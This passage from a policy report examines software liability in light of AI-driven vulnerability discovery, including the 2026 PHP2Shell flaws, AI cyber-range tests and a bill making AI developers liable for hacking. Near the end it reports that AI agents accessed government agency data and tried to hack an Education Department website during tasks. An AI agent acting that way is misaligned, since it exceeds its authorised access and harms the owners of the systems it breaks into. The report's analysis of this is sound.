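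American law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports that list their clients, the issues and bills they worked on, and the parts of the government they contacted. Each report gives one dollar total for the quarter, not an amount for each bill. If a vendor reports $3 million and lists a software liability bill among 40 others, it could have spent $2 million on that bill or $2,000. The reports also do not have to state whether the vendor supported or opposed the bill, which officials it met, or what it asked them to change.

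Much of the activity described above falls outside these reports. Testimony such as Ridge's does not count as a lobbying contact, and neither do written comments that a company files publicly with an agency. Separate state laws cover the lobbying of state legislatures, such as BSA's for UCITA. A trade association does not have to publish how much each member paid towards a campaign, so a company can stay silent on a bill while its association opposes it.

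British records contain less information. The statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not staff who lobby for their own employer, so a vendor's policy team does not have to appear in it. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, usually with only a few words on the subject of each. The EU's register gives each organisation's yearly lobbying spending in broad bands and, like the American reports, does not break it down by law.

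Letters and filings are therefore a better guide to what an industry wanted, because organisations use them to state a position and give reasons. They are still a selective record, since organisations choose what to publish. If a vendor privately persuaded an official never to propose a patching duty, the meeting might leave no trace, and there would be no failed bill to prompt anyone to look for one.

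## How does AI change the risk and the case for liability?

AI has made it much cheaper to find software flaws and turn them into exploits. It also helps vendors write patches, but it has helped operators less with installing them. Vendors therefore have less excuse for not looking for flaws in their own products, and both vendors and operators have less time to deal with flaws once someone finds them. Two US senators want AI companies to be liable when their systems hack into computers.

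### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). PHP also runs in many network appliances and embedded devices, so a flaw in it can affect a water company's firewall as well as its website. Volunteers and contractors on the PHP security team, some funded by the non-profit PHP Foundation, handle reports of flaws.

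In 2024 a developer repairing another problem noticed a weakness in how PHP manages memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that the team suspected an attacker could exploit it, but nobody found a way, which was one reason they left it unfixed. The team also drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, and the few people who knew that part of PHP well were busy. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

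On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher who had used AI privately reported that an attacker could use the old weakness to take over a server. That day OpenAI, also using AI, independently reported the same underlying problem. The security company Wiz, which had used AI as well, reported another line of attack on 24 August.

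The repair took ten weeks. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that it changed 390 files. The team planned to release the repair on 22 October with a patch for a second, related flaw. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

News of the flaws leaked two days early. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, along with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. About five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread.

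Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the foundation also accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the agreed embargo. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks, which Amazon detected on decoy servers, to 17 October, three days before the leak. Somebody outside the trusted group had apparently stolen the details or found the flaws independently, which partly supports Chainguard's decision.

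The PHP project released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed. Operators had faced much the same problem with Log4j five years earlier.

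### The damage that followed

The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not happen in the first days after the release. By 26 October, decoy servers run by a Dutch research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 break-ins, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

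Reports of victims came later that week. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cites one security company that saw at least six successful attacks and another, Dream, that described a suspected Chinese campaign against firewalls. The attackers reached servers affiliated with the US government, but needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control of the firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted and counts 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls and reports targets in four countries.

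*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the limited damage partly to the months of secrecy, which mostly held, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The full damage may not be known yet. A security expert told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, 2026). The same article cites a count of more than five million internet addresses running PHP, many of them on versions past end of life.

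The October repair also left one critical flaw open, which the project patched on 19 November along with six others, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". The dates are consistent with that, since the first known attack came two months after the August reports. However, a person had noticed the main weakness in 2024, and AI helped to show how dangerous it was.

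### How well AI finds and exploits flaws

AI has found serious flaws in many old programs, including PHP. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic published its results.

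Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at writing exploits. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

An attacker usually has to do more than exploit one flaw, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can take over whole simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. No model had taken over even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did so eight months earlier.

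The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody was defending the network. Security staff at a large bank might have stopped the attack, but a town waterworks often has no one watching for intruders, so the test may be fairly realistic for small utilities.

Hackers are using such tools outside the laboratory. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe an AI framework called ARTEX played a part in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

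However, attackers can still use old flaws. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) lists eight flaws that one group has used, with CVE numbers from 2014 to 2023. An operator that leaves a flaw unpatched for ten years is at risk even if attackers are slow to write exploits.

### Time from patch to attack

Attackers were getting faster before AI could write good exploits. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Publishing a patch helps attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison quicker.

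Searchlight Cyber reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw called wp2shell less than two days after it was patched. This is a single case, reported by a company that found the flaw and sells early warnings to its customers. In the PHP case, attackers started four days before the patch. The criminals who attacked MOVEit in 2023 also started before the patch, with no known help from AI, so an early attack does not prove that AI was responsible.

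### Too many reports

A person with an AI model can now produce a plausible report of a flaw in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to check it. Ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that never happens takes as long as confirming a real bug. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 CVE numbers and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. That is about seven such reports for every CVE number published.

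The team still had a backlog in October. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects, was taking weeks to review some reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports because too many were worthless AI output.

These delays matter for the duty to supply because a vendor that receives 120 reports may take weeks to reach the one that describes a serious flaw, and a court would have to decide whether the delay was negligent. If the law treats a vendor as knowing about every flaw that anyone reports, people who send in unchecked AI output could create legal risks for vendors with almost no effort. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a report to include enough evidence to reproduce the flaw.

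### AI-written patches

AI can also repair flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of them. The average cost per task was about $152. In October 2025 Google reported that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one.

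Large maintainers have kept up with the flaws AI finds. In a single Firefox release in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But Mozilla employs hundreds of people, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

AI can also check whether the original exploit still works on the patched program, write tests for features that the patch might have broken, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The PHP team uses an OpenAI system called Daybreak Red to check whether reported attacks work and to group reports with the same cause. A person still decides how serious each flaw is and writes or reviews every patch.

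The PHP case suggests why people are still involved. The 2024 repairs stalled because each would have caused trouble for somebody, and the team had to choose who would bear it. AI could have written all the competing versions quickly, but that would not have settled the argument. The patch the team finally released also missed a related flaw, even though several companies with advanced AI systems had been studying the problem for weeks.

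Cheaper patches weaken a vendor's claim that supporting an old product costs too much. They help less with installation. A model can test a patch for a pump controller on a simulated pump, but the water company still needs a safe time to install it.

### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The US government has responded by coordinating repairs without requiring them. Under Executive Order 14409, which promotes the secure use of advanced AI, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports of flaws from government and industry, use AI to help decide which are most urgent, and coordinate repairs across critical infrastructure.

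SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the White House, CISA and the departments of Treasury and Defense as participants, along with open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the government did not name. Anthropic was also expected to take part. Gold Eagle does not require companies to fix flaws. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes.

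The main question at the launch of the government's Gold Eagle programme was whether it could get flaws fixed as well as found, according to Hsiao (2026), *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

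That help would be useful, because early warning of the few flaws that threaten power stations could save operators a lot of work. But PHP's maintainers knew from 11 August which flaw was most urgent. They needed engineers, and a clearinghouse supplies those only if somebody pays for them. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for spies, as critics of the EU's reporting platform have warned.

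Gold Eagle could still affect liability indirectly. If it told a vendor about a serious flaw and the vendor did nothing for six months, a customer could use the warning as evidence that the vendor knew about the flaw. This might lead vendors to fix flaws, but it might also deter them from joining a voluntary programme. Congress could bar customers from using the warnings in court, though that would remove much of the pressure on vendors.

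### Does reasonable care now include an AI scan?

In a negligence case, cheap AI scanning makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it could not reasonably have found a flaw. American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

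where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a vendor's pump software has a flaw with a 4% chance of costing its customers $10 million, an expected loss of $400,000. If the only way to find the flaw is a $500,000 audit by human experts, the vendor is not negligent for skipping it. Now suppose an AI scan costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The scan would reduce the expected loss by $200,000, so a vendor that skipped it would probably be negligent.

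The burden includes the time engineers spend checking false alarms as well as the price of the scan. If the scan produces 100 false alarms and each takes $1,000 worth of an engineer's time to check, the total rises to $120,000, which is still less than $200,000. With 300 false alarms, the total would be $320,000, and the vendor could reasonably decline to run the scan. This defence will become weaker as AI tools become more accurate.

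Vendors could not protect themselves by all refusing to scan, because *The T.J. Hooper*, the case about tugboats without radios, established that a whole industry can be careless. But a court could not fairly expect a vendor to use a tool it was unable to get. OpenAI, for example, offers Daybreak Red only to approved defenders, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

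A clean scan does not prove that a product is safe. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how serious the memory problem was. A vendor that ran a good scan and missed a flaw was therefore not necessarily careless. Jurors may find that hard to accept if the plaintiff's expert finds the same flaw in an afternoon with a newer model. The court should judge the vendor by what was possible when it made its decision.

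The effect could be greater in Europe, because the Product Liability Directive does not require a victim to prove carelessness. If a leading AI model could have found the flaw, the "development risk" defence should fail, even if the vendor had no access to the model. A flaw that was undiscoverable at the time of sale may also become discoverable while the vendor can still update the product, and the defence would then fail too.

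A rule that makes vendors liable only for flaws they know about would especially discourage them from running AI scans, because one scan can produce a long list of possible flaws. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating a vendor as knowing about any flaw that a widely available scan would have found.

### Flaws that seem harmless

Vendors have always put off repairing flaws that nobody can exploit. The PHP case shows the danger of assuming that this will remain true.

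Suppose a firewall vendor whose product contained PHP had noticed the memory problem in 2024, looked for a way to exploit it, found none and taken no further action. A court would probably consider that reasonable, given what people knew then. The vendor would have more trouble explaining why it had not looked again by the summer of 2026, when AI models were turning old bugs into exploits.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar problem. It bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which it defines as those that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. The PHP weakness did not appear to meet that definition in 2024 but clearly did by August 2026, although the code had not changed. A vendor relying on an old assessment could therefore be selling a product that no longer complied.

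The law could require vendors to keep a list of the flaws they have put off fixing and to retest them whenever better tools appear. With AI, those tests take little effort. This duty would be more practical than requiring vendors to repair every suspicious bug immediately. Large programs contain thousands of such bugs, most of which will never matter, and each repair can introduce new problems. The PHP repair touched hundreds of files and still left a gap. The list would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued, so some vendors would prefer not to write one unless the law required it.

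Operators make the same assumption about flaws when they decide what to patch. CISA's directive lets federal agencies delay patching some flaws unless they are added to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, and that listing may come too late to protect the first victim.

### Less time for both duties

The PHP team released its patches 71 days after Calif's report. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 25 September, the day the team first put its proposed repair up for review. CERT/CC might well have allowed more time for such a deep repair, but attackers who find the same flaw will not wait for a patch before using it.

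Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. When two groups with similar tools find a flaw at the same time, a criminal or spy agency with similar tools may soon find it too. That makes each week of secrecy more dangerous and supports a shorter deadline for vendors. However, a rushed patch might have fixed even less than the October patch did, or crashed the websites that installed it. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix flaws "without delay" lets regulators accept ten weeks for a repair to 390 files but reject the same delay for a default password.

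Operators can do even less. CISA's shortest patching deadline is three days and India's guidance suggests 12 hours, but meeting either would not have protected an organisation that attackers reached on 17 October, when it had no patch to install. Many website owners took their sites offline in October, but a water company cannot simply switch off its pumps. It has to rely more on keeping its control systems off the internet and detecting intruders early.

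Faster attacks also complicate the rule that a vendor is liable only until it releases a patch. Suppose a vendor releases a patch at noon on Friday, and attackers use the flaw to shut down a utility on Saturday night. The utility would bear the whole loss, although it had no realistic chance to test the patch. Lawmakers could keep the vendor liable for a short period after release, perhaps a week for ordinary computers and longer for control systems. But a long period would give operators less reason to hurry, even though attackers may need only two days to exploit the flaw.

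When courts decide whether a customer was at fault, they consider whether it patched soon enough. Waiting two months to install a patch on an internet-facing computer was hard to defend at the time of WannaCry and is harder to defend now. The same delay may still be reasonable for a controller on an isolated network.

### Should AI developers share the liability?

If an attacker uses an AI model to break into a utility, the model's developer may also bear some responsibility. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and its operator here is whoever runs it, not the utility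 it attacks.

The bill came after a month in which Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Current law deals poorly with such cases. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only if somebody intentionally gained access without permission. If an agent breaks into a website during a task that nobody meant to involve hacking, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone had the necessary intent. Victims also cannot use the statute to sue a developer for negligent software design.

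Supporters can argue for holding AI developers liable on much the same grounds as software vendors. The developer decides how capable a model is, what safeguards it has and who may use it. It can monitor how people use a model on its own servers and cut off those who attack others. It also earns money from the model, while strangers suffer the damage. A utility will rarely recover anything from a hacker overseas, but it can find and sue an AI developer, which has assets to pay damages.

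These arguments are most persuasive when an agent breaks into a system on its own, because no human chose the target and only the developer and the person running the agent could have prevented the attack. The arguments are weaker when a criminal misuses a model. The developer is then in roughly the same position as a company whose network scanner a criminal has used, although a scanner cannot plan and carry out most of the attack.

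The main argument against the bill is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Calif had to build a working exploit to show that the PHP weakness was dangerous, and PHP's maintainers use OpenAI's system to check whether reported attacks work. If AI developers faced prosecution whenever somebody misused those abilities, they might withdraw them from small projects and unknown researchers first. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software could then lose access, while large companies would keep it. Protecting developers that vet their users and maintain reasonable safeguards from prosecution would reduce this risk.

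The bill would also do little about attackers beyond the reach of American courts. A spy agency can run its own models. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. If customers moved to foreign or open models to avoid restrictions, American developers would lose business and utilities would not be much safer.

Proof would be difficult too. Investigators may be able to tell that an exploit was AI-assisted, as in the firewall campaign, without knowing which model the attackers used, and the attackers may have used several. An agent that acts on its own usually leaves records with the company that runs it, so those cases would be easier for victims to prove if they could obtain the records.

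Making AI developers defendants could also help software vendors. In states where a jury divides fault among everyone responsible, the vendor of a flawed pump controller could argue that the AI developer should pay half. That would be fair if the developer had ignored obvious misuse. But the vendor could have prevented the flaw just as easily no matter who found it, and paying a smaller share of the damages would give it less reason to prevent the next flaw. Congress could let victims recover the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

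The Hawley-Murphy bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, so the senators will probably have to reintroduce it.
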